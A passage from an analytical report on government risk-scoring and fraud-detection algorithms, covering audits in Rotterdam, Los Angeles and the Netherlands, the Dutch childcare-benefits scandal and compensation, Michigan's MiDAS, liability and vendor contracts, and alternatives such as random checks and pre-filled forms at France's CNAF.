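| Denmark, 2024 | UDK defended it, with no known withdrawal |
| Los Angeles, 2019 | The police scrapped the list of people and changed a separate tool for forecasting crime locations |
| Netherlands, 2022 | The six failing systems stayed in use at first, and the police dropped theirs in December 2025 |
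| UK, 2026 | The IMA took no further action |

According to WIRED, which investigated Rotterdam's model with Lighthouse Reports, the city paused it after government-backed auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results and that people could not tell whether it had flagged them. The journalists often get the credit for ending the model. Van Schie and colleagues, for example, write that the city discontinued it in 2023 after the journalists' exposé, though their own table gives its last year as 2021. The journalists' findings were more detailed and showed the public how the model worked, but the auditors made theirs while it was still running.

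The Los Angeles police had suspended the chronic-offender programme in August 2018, seven months before the review appeared, but the review still mattered because the force had been planning a revised version. In April 2019 the police chief announced plans to scrap the programme, partly in response to the audit, as Police Magazine (2019) reported. Courthouse News adds that the force would also rework its strategies for high-crime areas. The inspector general could not tell whether PredPol, the location-forecasting tool, reduced crime, but that uncertainty was evidently not enough to end its use. The force kept it for the time being and announced changes that October, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

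The Dutch government's immediate response to the audit was mild. The state secretary for digitisation promised to fix the problems, asked ministries' own technology and privacy officers whether the six failing systems could safely stay in use, and was satisfied with their answers. In effect, people inside government accepted, for the time being, risks that an outside auditor had rated high.

The police phased out the Crime Anticipation System from 1 December 2025 after their own evaluation, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026), the justice minister said that the system no longer met current standards, that its practical value was unclear and that fixing it would take more effort than it was worth. He stressed that it had scored areas and never people, but conceded that it might have led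 to closer policing of some neighbourhoods. The Court of Audit's criticism probably contributed to the withdrawal, since the police had set up a working group to follow it up. But the withdrawal came three and a half years after the audit, and the minister did not mention the audit in his explanation.

In these cases, the quality of the evidence was a poor predictor of how the agency responded. The most detailed audit examined a model no longer in use, and the audit with the least access did not sway the agency it examined. The official auditors in Rotterdam and Los Angeles were both part of the system that officials answer to, which plausibly made them harder to ignore, but there are too few cases to be sure.

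### Why these cases give no failure rate

These cases don't show that most ranking systems fail, because nobody chose them at random. Lighthouse Reports focused on Rotterdam because it disclosed the most, and campaigners had pressed for the Los Angeles review. The Court of Audit picked algorithms with a large impact and a high risk of misuse, and warned that its results don't support general conclusions about government.

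Suppose a country has 100 systems, and auditors examine the nine that worry them most and find that six fail. The true failure rate could be anywhere from 6%, if all the other systems are sound, to 97%, if they are all faulty. The audit alone cannot narrow that range, for the same reason that an agency cannot learn its base rate by checking only the people it suspects.

Audits could overstate how common failures are, because auditors look for trouble, or understate it, because the agencies with the most to hide may also be the best at refusing access. Rotterdam got international criticism for a model it had already suspended, while dozens of cities that disclosed less got none, which gives others little reason to open their files.

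"Failure" also covers very different problems. The Dutch benefits office failed because it had weak control over who could access its systems, Rotterdam's model gave higher scores to people with poor Dutch, and officers in Los Angeles ignored their own point system. A total that combined these failures would have no clear meaning.

To estimate a failure rate, auditors would have to draw systems at random from a complete list and test them all against the same criteria. The Netherlands is better prepared for this than most countries because it has a public register of algorithms and a published set of requirements. But according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), in October 2024 the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. About half had no proper risk assessment, and only 5% were in the register, so a random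 sample from the register would have missed nearly all of them.

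## Who is responsible, and what remedy people receive

When an audit or a court finds that a ranking has harmed people, somebody has to explain the harm, somebody may deserve blame, and somebody has to pay. These can be three different parties, and a person the agency wrongly selected may get nothing from any of them.

### The problem of many hands

Suppose Ruth's agency orders her to repay £4,000 in wages that belong to another worker. At least six groups contributed to the mistake.

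| Who | What they controlled | What they can truthfully reply |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | The rule that officials must recover every overpayment | They never chose Ruth |
| Managers | The target, the number of checks and the time for each | They worked within the law and the budget |
| The tax office that supplied the data | The wage records | It passed on what the employer had reported |
| The software vendor | The program | The agency tested and accepted it |
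| The agency's analysts | The features and weights | The model only picked cases to check |
| The caseworker | The finding | He had seven minutes, and the record looked clear |

All six replies can be true at once. In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

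Answering for a system, being at fault and being liable are different things. Answering for a system means explaining it to a forum such as a parliament, which a minister may have to do for events that happened under someone else. A person is at fault if they did something wrong or failed to do something they should have done. Liability is a legal duty to pay, and someone other than the person at fault may pay, as when an insurance fund covered the Pasco County sheriff's settlement.

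Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands, where many people contribute to one outcome. It can hold the whole organisation responsible, or the person at the top, or every member equally, or each person according to their own part. The last is the fairest but the hardest, because the forum has to reconstruct who knew and did what.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits case

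The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the correct amount later, so an honest parent can end up owing money. The tax authorities, who run the scheme, adopted a "risk classification model" in 2013 to choose which applications and renewals to investigate.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) draws on the data regulator's investigation and parliamentary documents to describe the model, which scored each application for the risk that it was inaccurate. One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship got higher scores. The model also had a self-learning element, so its risk profiles could change without a programmer deciding to change them.

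If the model selected a parent, payments stopped immediately. A civil servant then reviewed the file but could not see what had produced the high score. Parents had to prove that they were entitled to the money, and those who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of fraud detection, which gave them an incentive to recover large sums whether or not the accusations were right.

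If a parent made a small mistake, such as not signing the childcare contract or paying part of their own contribution late, officials could demand back everything the parent had received and label them a fraudster. Officials automatically treated parents with that label as having acted with intent or gross negligence if they had to repay more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. Those parents could not repay in instalments, and some families lost their homes.

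### Failed appeals and the government's resignation

Parents could appeal, but for years the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, read the law as allowing either the full benefit or none. So a parent who proved that the error was tiny could still lose the entire benefit. The court abandoned that reading in October 2019 and later admitted it had kept to it for too long.

A parliamentary committee investigated in 2020 and published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authorities and ministers. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won that election and led the next government. Prosecutors had decided earlier in January not to open a criminal investigation.

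The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authorities €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in the risk model. In April 2022 it fined them another €3.7 million for a separate fraud blacklist. The fines publicly established that the State had broken the law, but the money went to another part of the State rather than to the parents.

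In Bovens's terms, the people at the top were held responsible through the resignation, and the organisation through the fines. Nobody systematically examined what each individual had done. Parliament may not have had all the evidence. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, published in October 2026, reports that the finance ministry had not shared a "data vault" of sensitive documents with a parliamentary inquiry, and that an independent investigation is under way.

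Sandra Palmen is the minister now responsible for the recovery operation. As a government lawyer, she was one of the officials who warned early on about the injustice.

### Compensation up to late 2026

By October 2026 about 70,000 people had applied for compensation, and officials had recognised 44,000 of them as victims. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000. According to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers from March, about 60% of parents received that minimum after an individual assessment, and the average was about €40,400. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, more than a thousand times the two fines combined. Basic compensation accounted for just over €1.7 billion of this, and the rest included paying off parents' debts. The total budget is now approaching €12 billion.

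Parents can claim more if their actual losses were higher. Nearly 20,000 had applied by March 2026, and about 3,300 had received a result. One way to claim is through a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, where the average award was more than €76,000. In September the foundation was completing about 300 claims a month but needed at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

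Courts have had little success in speeding this up. By the end of 2025, they had set the recovery agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them (79%). In December 2026, the Council of State concluded that it could not set a realistic deadline for overdue decisions on actual losses (Raad van State, *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen*, 2026). It will keep giving the agency the standard two weeks, and the agency will presumably keep missing that deadline.

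The recovery operation has wrongly rejected some parents and wrongly accepted others. Its quick first test turned away 14,805 parents whom officials recognised as victims after a fuller assessment. According to the newspaper NRC, as cited in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), seven people closely involved in the assessments said that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. At €30,000 or more each, their compensation would total at least €600 million.

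The ministry did not expressly deny this, but replied that a sound figure would require reassessing every file. That is correct, and the accounts of seven insiders are no substitute for a random sample of files. But according to internal emails and memos NRC saw, senior officials and politicians had ignored repeated warnings, and the wrong payments had delayed help for real victims. The government does not plan to recover the money. A stricter test would have saved some of it, but would have required more parents to prove their case to the same state that had wrongly disbelieved them.

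The law has also been slow to settle who counts as a victim. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the State liable to the children of one mother, from whom the tax authorities had reclaimed large sums over eight years. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* explains that liability to a parent does not automatically extend to the children. The court made an exception because officials could have foreseen that the family would fall into severe hardship. It has not yet decided how much the children should receive, and it stressed that the ruling does not cover every child affected by the scandal.

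### What the model caused and what the law caused

Much of the harm in the scandal had causes other than the risk model, which is the best-known part outside the Netherlands. Nadia, a hypothetical parent without Dutch citizenship, has childcare costs of €10,000 a year. She receives €9,000 in benefit and should pay the other €1,000 herself, but she pays only €800, and an official then labels her a fraudster.

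| | Officials reclaim everything | Officials reduce the benefit in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Sum to repay | €9,000 | €180 |
| Above the €3,000 limit | Yes | No |
| Repayment in instalments | Refused | Available |

The model's citizenship factor made officials more likely to open Nadia's file than the file of a Dutch parent who had made the same mistake. But the model played no part in turning a €200 shortfall into a €9,000 debt. If officials had picked files at random, they would have demanded the same sum from somebody else. A fairer ranking would have spread these debts more equally without making them smaller.

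The third cause of the suspended payments was the managers' decision to stop Nadia's money because of a high score, when they could have sent her a letter instead.

Other evidence supports this. The tax authorities reclaimed money from the mother in the Hague case for 2007, 2011 and 2012, before the model existed, and the court based its ruling on the size and accumulation of the debts. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. Officials had pursued them because they all used a childcare agency suspected of fraud, not because of individual scores.

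A parent whose citizenship pushed her above the model's threshold still suffered a separate wrong, discrimination, even if the official found nothing and restarted her payments. Amnesty International argued that the compensation announced in 2021 offered no redress for that discrimination. It also acknowledged that the model was a small part of the scandal and did not explain all the harm. The published compensation figures do not show how many of the 44,000 recognised parents the model had selected, so its share of the harm cannot be calculated from them.

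### Michigan's MiDAS

In Michigan, software also made the final accusation, a step that Dutch officials took themselves. The state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, which compared claimants' records with employers' reports and treated mismatches as possible fraud.

One of its methods was to spread a person's earnings evenly over the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Her total earnings of $7,800, spread over 13 weeks, come to $600 a week. She therefore appears to have hidden $600 in each week she claimed benefits, though she earned nothing in those weeks.

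MiDAS then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they did not reply within ten days, or if they chose certain answers, it could issue a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalty was generally four times the disputed sum, on top of repayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $2,500 would owe $12,500 before interest. The state collected the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

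After a federal lawsuit, the agency reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the agency had made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of about 22,000 fully automated findings put the error rate at 93%, the figure people usually quote. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and an error rate of 44% is still terrible for accusations of fraud. A reversal means the agency withdrew the finding of fraud, but some of these people may still have received too much by mistake.

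Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency in September 2015, after it had seized Bauserman's tax refund. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, they argued that the agency had taken their property without due process, meaning proper notice and a chance to respond. The agency argued that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit ran from the day the agency took someone's property, not from the day it accused them of fraud, so two of the three claims had been filed in time.

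In July 2022 the same court ruled that people could claim damages from the state for such constitutional violations, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million. The two reviewed groups contained about 44,000 wrong findings, so an equal split would give about $450 for each, before legal fees. Refunds of the money the agency had taken were separate. The Netherlands has recognised about the same number of victims and paid them an average of roughly €40,000 each. The harms were not identical, but the difference also reflects who set the amounts. The Dutch government set its payments under intense political pressure, while the parties to a lawsuit agreed on the $20 million.

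### Remedies for people who were never penalised

Most remedies require a decision that took something from someone, so they do little for the people Ruth's agency selected and then cleared.

| Remedy | Does it reach someone who was selected and then cleared? |
|---|---|
| Correcting the data | Only if a record was wrong |
| Reopening past cases | Rarely, because there is no penalty to reverse |
| Repayment | Only if the agency withheld money during the check |
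| Damages | In principle, if the person can show harm |
| Deleting the data | Yes, if the agency had no right to keep it |
| Ending use of the system | Yes, but only by preventing another selection |

The Dutch student-grant repayments could not compensate students whom inspectors visited and cleared, because those students had paid nothing that the government could return. *Bauserman* has the same limitation because the court tied the claim to the loss of property. Someone who was accused through MiDAS but lost no money would have had trouble using it.

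European data protection law is more promising. In 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case against the Austrian postal service, which had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings. The court held that people can claim compensation for distress, however minor, if a breach of the GDPR caused it. But they must prove the harm as well as the breach. A claimant who spent two worried weeks finding bank statements might qualify if the scoring was unlawful. Few lawyers would take on such a small claim individually, so it would have to be part of a group claim. The claimant would also first need to know that a score was involved.

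Deletion has two drawbacks. If the agency erases its list of selected people before they receive compensation, nobody can identify them later. Erasing a person's record also does not change a model already trained on it unless somebody retrains the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission dealt with this problem by requiring Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete both its users' photos and the algorithms it had developed from them. A court that found an agency's training data unlawful could make a similar order.

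A simpler remedy would be a fixed payment to everyone whom an agency selects and then clears. This would also improve the agency's choice of threshold. In the earlier example with 100,000 claims, the agency gained £30,000 by going from 250 checks to 1,000, which meant checking another 715 people who had committed no fraud. If it had to pay each of them £50, the extra checks would lose it £5,750, so it would have a reason to make fewer.

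The payment would also go to some people whose fraud had not been caught, and caseworkers under pressure to save money might look for a trivial error to avoid clearing someone. Paying only when a check involves a suspended payment or a home visit would limit the expense, but it would also give managers a reason to check people by letter instead.

### What a contract with a vendor can change

When a company supplies the model, its contract with the agency usually divides the risk. The company may promise that the software meets a specification, agree to cover certain losses and cap the total it will pay. Suppose the company earns £2 million and caps its liability at the same amount. If a fault leads to wrongful debts that cost £12 million to put right, the company owes at most £2 million and the agency bears at least £10 million. If the agency approved the specification that contained the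 fault, the company may owe nothing.

Such a contract settles how the agency and the company divide any payment between them. It does not take away Ruth's rights, because she never agreed to it. Under the GDPR, an agency that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for the processing even if a company carries it out. If both are partly responsible for the harm, Ruth can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other. A company that only processes data for the agency is liable if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or ignored the agency's lawful instructions.

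British equality law is stricter about delegation. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about facial recognition, South Wales Police could not show that its software was free of racial or sex bias, partly because the manufacturer treated the training data as a trade secret. The Court of Appeal accepted that the company might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that the police could not delegate their duty to consider equality and had never taken reasonable steps to check the software themselves. The same reasoning should apply to a benefits office that buys a scoring model.

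An agency largely cannot delegate its legal duties, but it can sign a contract that leaves it unable to carry them out. If it has no right to inspect the code or test the model on its own data, it remains responsible for a system it cannot check.

Holding only the agency liable also has a weakness, because the vendor may be the only party that understands the fault and may sell the same product to other agencies. In a separate federal case, Michigan claimants sued individual officials and companies that had worked on MiDAS. American states are generally immune from damages claims in federal court, which gives claimants a reason to sue officials and companies, although the $20 million came from the state.

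Under the EU AI Act, an agency that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, can take on the developer's duties as well as its own. Agencies often adjust a purchased ranking model to their own cases, which could count as a substantial modification.

An agency should buy a model only if the contract lets its own staff and outside auditors examine the code, the training data and the test results. The contract should also let the agency stop using the model without a penalty if a test reveals a serious problem, and keep the records it would need to find and compensate the people the model selected.

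## Whether ranking is better than the alternatives

An agency could avoid many of these disputes by not ranking people. It would then need another way to find or prevent errors, which would have its own costs and mistakes.

### The case for ranking

Supporters of ranking start from the premises that an agency can check only a small share of the people it deals with, and that errors and fraud are more common in some circumstances than in others. They also assume that staff who follow a good score find more errors and fraud per check, and therefore disturb fewer people who have done nothing wrong.

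Staff time restricts some kinds of check far more than others. CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports that about 700 inspectors carried out 83,196 on-site checks in 2025, while automated checks numbered 27.5 million, about two for each of CNAF's 13.5 million recipients. An agency also creates some of its own workload if its forms are easy to get wrong.

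The claim that errors are unevenly spread is convincing if it comes from a random sample. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of an ethics working group, reports that 31% of single-parent households have a lasting overpayment, compared with 18% of all households. If an agency has only arrest records or old investigations, the apparent pattern may only reflect where officials looked.

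Staff usually find more problems by following a score than by checking cases at random, as with the DWP's advances model. But random selection is easy to beat, and Amsterdam's model hardly did better than the city's caseworkers. An agency might get much of the gain just by checking its largest payments.

How many innocent people ranking spares depends on whether the agency uses it to make fewer checks. In the earlier example with 100,000 claims, staff would need 3,000 random checks to find as much fraud as 1,000 ranked ones, and would check 2,000 more innocent people. But if the agency makes 1,000 checks either way, ranking spares only 40 innocent people.

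Ranking can also select the same people repeatedly. According to CNAF's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), the agency leaves at least 12 months between checks prompted by its model, or 18 if the last check changed nothing. A household whose score stayed high could therefore face seven checks in ten years, even if every check found its payments correct. The agency planned to lengthen the gap to 24 months from March 2026, which would lower the maximum to five. If it instead checked a random 1% of households each year, each household would be checked once every 100 years on average.

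### The argument against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a general case against using machine learning to predict people's futures and basing decisions about them on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They then checked eight of these for seven flaws, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's child-welfare score. The last column of the table covers how far each flaw affects a model that looks for past overpayments.

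| Flaw | What goes wrong | Effect on checks for past overpayments |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without intervention | A good prediction does not show which action would help | Weaker, because a check can correct the payment |
| Mismatched target | The recorded outcome differs from what matters | Strong |
| Distribution shift | The training data come from other people, places or times | Strong, unless the agency uses recent random samples |
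| Limits to prediction | Social outcomes are hard to foresee | Weaker, because the overpayment already exists |
| Unequal performance | Technical fixes cannot remove the conflict between fairness measures | Strong |
| Lack of contestability | Proper explanations and appeals use up the savings | Strong |
| Strategic behaviour | People change their answers to get a better score | Depends on the inputs |

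Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that developers should have to show why a system is not harmful, rather than critics having to prove that it is. CNAF's working group similarly recorded that the agency must prove its models do not discriminate.

The eight systems Wang and colleagues studied are a weak basis for a presumption against all others, particularly as they were chosen for their importance and available documentation. Some of the partial evidence is the researchers' own analysis or comes from similar systems. Flaws in ranking also don't show that another method would do better. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

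Most of the benefit and tax models discussed here also fall outside Wang and colleagues' definition, because these models estimate whether an error already exists. A well-known defence of prediction uses the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who needs only a forecast because the umbrella does not affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that few public decisions are like this. Choosing which file to check comes close, since opening a file does not change whether the agency overpaid a family last year. But detaining people or putting them on a police list can change what happens to them next.

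*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often rely on underdeveloped notions of legitimacy. Wang and colleagues adopt no particular theory of legitimacy and require only that a system meet its stated goals of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. In the abstract of their paper's 2024 journal version, they replaced "presumptively illegitimate" with the claim that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". The newer claim is easier to defend because evidence about performance can settle it.

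### Whether people choose better

An agency that drops its model and goes back to picking files by judgment may keep the bias and lose the means of detecting it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that algorithms can make discrimination much easier to prove, because outsiders can examine the whole decision process. The Rotterdam journalists, for example, could isolate the effect of gender on the scores, but nobody can do that with a caseworker's hunches. Kleinberg and colleagues add that building an algorithm forces people to be specific, which exposes trade-offs between competing values.

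They also warn that these benefits "do not happen automatically". Most agencies disclose far less than Rotterdam did, and a secret model may be harder to examine than a caseworker's decision, because a tribunal can at least ask the caseworker for reasons. The argument compares scores only with human judgment and leaves out random selection, which needs neither and which an auditor can verify by repeating the draw.

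### Universal checks and published rules

| Method | Cost | Error | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | The same per check, with less money recovered | Misses most errors, but shows how common they are | Everyone has the same chance of a check |
| Universal checks | Low if automated, prohibitive if inspectors visit | Misses only what the check cannot detect, but can repeat one mistake for everyone | Everyone gets the same check |
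| Published rules | Low | Often cruder than a good score | Can still burden one group more |
| Pre-filled data | High at first, then low | Prevents errors, but copies mistakes in the source | People with unusual income benefit less |

CNAF reports that in 2025 the average automated check corrected €16, the average document check €470 and the average on-site check €5,730. Inspectors mostly visit households where the agency expects errors, so visiting everyone would correct much less per visit. It would also take about 160 years at the 2025 pace. Universal checks are therefore realistic only where computers can do them, and Michigan's MiDAS shows that such checks can do serious harm if the agency treats every mismatch as fraud.

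An agency could publish a rule that it checks every household that receives more than €1,400 a month. Wang and colleagues favour such categories for some decisions. They point to the first US Covid-19 vaccinations, when officials gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people. The public could understand the order and argue about it. They contrast this with an imagined state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. Families could no longer tell in advance when a child would be allowed to drive.

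Wang and colleagues also summarise Johnson and Zhang's argument against rules, which is that officials rarely define a rule's aim precisely or test whether it works, that the categories are crude, and that organised groups can lobby for special treatment. Wang and colleagues reply that officials could test their rules, and that simple formulas often match the accuracy of machine learning. Their reply is sound on accuracy, but it does not show that simple rules treat people equally. The Dutch student-grant profile used a few simple criteria and still discriminated indirectly.

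### Random selection in France

At the November 2025 meeting, CNAF's working group discussed whether the model could avoid reflecting people's economic situation. According to the minutes, random selection is the only alternative, because many benefits, including those most prone to error, depend on income. Also according to the minutes, the Council of Europe has urged agencies since 2017 to abandon targeting models, and CNAF will find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks.

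The figures in the minutes show that ranking can concentrate checks on one group. Single-parent households account for 27% of large, lasting overpayments, which implies that they make up about 16% of all recipient households. Under the 2018 model, they made up 49% of the top 1% of scores. They were about twice as likely as other households to have such an overpayment, but about five times as likely to be in the top 1%. Even accurate scores can magnify such a difference, because the agency checks only the households with the highest scores.

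Random selection would reduce single parents' share of checks to about 16%, but about 82% of checks would find no overpayment of the kind CNAF targets. The working group expected that checking more people would also reduce single parents' share. About half of the households checked would be single-parent households if CNAF checked the top 1% (138,000 households), compared with 40% to 43% if it checked the top 5% (690,000). But the number of single-parent households checked would rise from about 69,000 to at least 276,000.

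A partial lottery would be a compromise. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard, though they doubt that this suits decisions such as bail. CNAF could choose 138,000 households at random from the top 5% of its ranking instead of checking the entire top 1%. Under the 2018 model, this would have lowered single parents' share of the households selected from 49% to 43%, and each household in the top 5% would have had a one-in-five chance of a check. The agency would probably find fewer overpayments.

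*Amendement N° AS382* (Taillé-Polian, Corbière and colleagues, 2025) would have required an agency to choose its checks at random, ignoring family situation, household income and the benefits received, unless it had information or facts suggesting fraud. The MPs who proposed it argued that CNAF's algorithm targets the most vulnerable people and spares those on high incomes. Parliament rejected the amendment.

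The amendment would have ended the concentration on single parents, but also ruled out sensible kinds of random selection. For example, CNAF could not have drawn more of its random checks from people who receive the in-work benefit, where errors make up a larger share of payments than in housing aid. *Les indus et erreurs de la Caisse nationale des allocations familiales* (Ray and Dessigny, 2026), a parliamentary report, put the errors left after two years at 24% of in-work benefit payments and 8% of housing aid in 2024.

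### Preventing errors with pre-filled forms

Since March 2025 CNAF has filled in quarterly income forms for people on the minimum-income and in-work benefits, using data from employers and social security bodies. Recipients can correct the figures before confirming them. According to CNAF's *Solidarité à la source, un an après* (2026), about 6.4 million people receive these forms, and recipients confirmed 96% of the forms unchanged in January 2026. Before the reform, about six in ten forms contained an error.

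The 96% is not an accuracy rate, because some people may confirm a form without reading it and employers sometimes send wrong or late figures. For better evidence, CNAF went back to 1,800 files from its random samples and worked out which errors pre-filling would have prevented. Ray and Dessigny report the resulting projection that errors left after two years would fall from 8.9% of payments to 6.8%, or by about €1.8 billion. That is slightly more than the €1.68 billion that all of CNAF's checks corrected in 2025. Both amounts include underpayments and overpayments. The projection still needs confirmation, and CNAF will not publish the first two-year figure that fully reflects the reform until February 2028.

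The reform also weakens CNAF's argument that it needs the scoring model to get its accounts in order. In May 2026 the national audit court certified the family branch's accounts, with reservations, for the first time since it certified the 2021 accounts. Ray and Dessigny attribute the certification partly to pre-filling.

Pre-filling works only if people can correct bad data easily. CNAF accepts most of their corrections without examining them. Accepting every correction would cost a net €25 million a year more than rejecting them all, far less than the estimated €1.1 billion that the reform saved in 2025.

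In July 2026 CNAF extended pre-filling to first-time claims, but the system still leaves out self-employed earnings, maintenance payments and foreign income, and cannot establish whether someone has moved in with a partner. The working group expected CNAF to move staff to checks chosen by the model as pre-filling made other checks unnecessary. People whose income the system does not cover could then face more scrutiny. Pre-filling therefore reduces the need for ranking but does not make the remaining ranking fairer.

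### When a small random share is worth its cost

An agency that keeps its ranking can still reserve some checks for random selection. The cost is easy to estimate:

*cost = random checks × (precision of the checks they replace − base rate) × value of each overpayment found*

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claimants, of whom 10% have a serious overpayment. It checks the 10,000 with the highest scores and finds 4,000 overpayments, a precision of 40%. Near the threshold, precision is 25%. If staff replace the 500 lowest-ranked of these checks with random ones, they find 50 overpayments instead of 125. If each overpayment is worth £1,000, the loss is £75,000. The agency also disturbs 75 more people whose payments were correct.

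In return, it learns that the base rate is about 10%, give or take 2.6 percentage points. About 30 of the 50 overpayments would be among people the ranking would have missed, which suggests a recall of roughly 40%. Staff can look for patterns in those 30 cases to improve the model. The improvements offset the loss from random selection if they raise the total found by about 2%.

A small agency learns less from random checks. If it makes 200 checks a year and chooses 5% of them at random, it gets ten random checks, which reveal almost nothing. It could combine several years' results or share a sample with similar agencies. Rare outcomes also need larger samples, since 500 random checks would find only about ten instances of an outcome with a 2% base rate.

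CNAF's sample seems easily worth its cost. It uses about 6,000 on-site checks a year, or 7% of the 2025 total. Even if those checks corrected nothing, replacing them with average on-site checks would add only about €34 million in corrections, or 2% of the total. CNAF used the sample to estimate that fraud in 2023 was between €3.8 billion and €4.7 billion, when staff had detected only €375 million. CNAF considers the estimate an upper limit, because it counts every overpayment in a file as fraud if any of them is. The sample also made it possible to test pre-filling.

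### When selection leads to an offer of help

In 2025 CNAF used income data to identify about 100,000 recipients of housing aid who might also qualify for the in-work benefit, and told them so. Within three months a quarter of them had begun a claim, and 10,500 people now receive the benefit. Anyone CNAF contacted by mistake lost at most the time spent on a failed claim.

The threshold for writing to someone can therefore be much lower than for investigating them. Suppose each letter costs €20, including the time people waste on failed claims, and a successful claimant gains €1,500. Writing is then worthwhile even if a letter has only a 2% chance of leading to a successful claim. Wang and colleagues likewise hold that a system that imposes burdens needs more justification than one that offers opportunities.

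When an agency offers help, the people it never contacts lose out, which raises a separate problem of equality. Prediction alone is also less useful here than in choosing files to check, because the people most likely to qualify may not be the ones who need a letter to prompt them. Some of the 10,500 might have applied anyway. CNAF could measure the letters' effect by delaying them for a random group and comparing how many people in each group claimed.

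CNAF's ethics committee asked why the new scoring model looks only for overpayments. The director replied that the agency was preparing a separate model to find people missing out on the in-work benefit. Keeping the two models separate would be wise, because inspectors could otherwise use a list meant for offering help to choose whom to investigate. Something similar may have happened with Chicago's list of people at risk of being shot.
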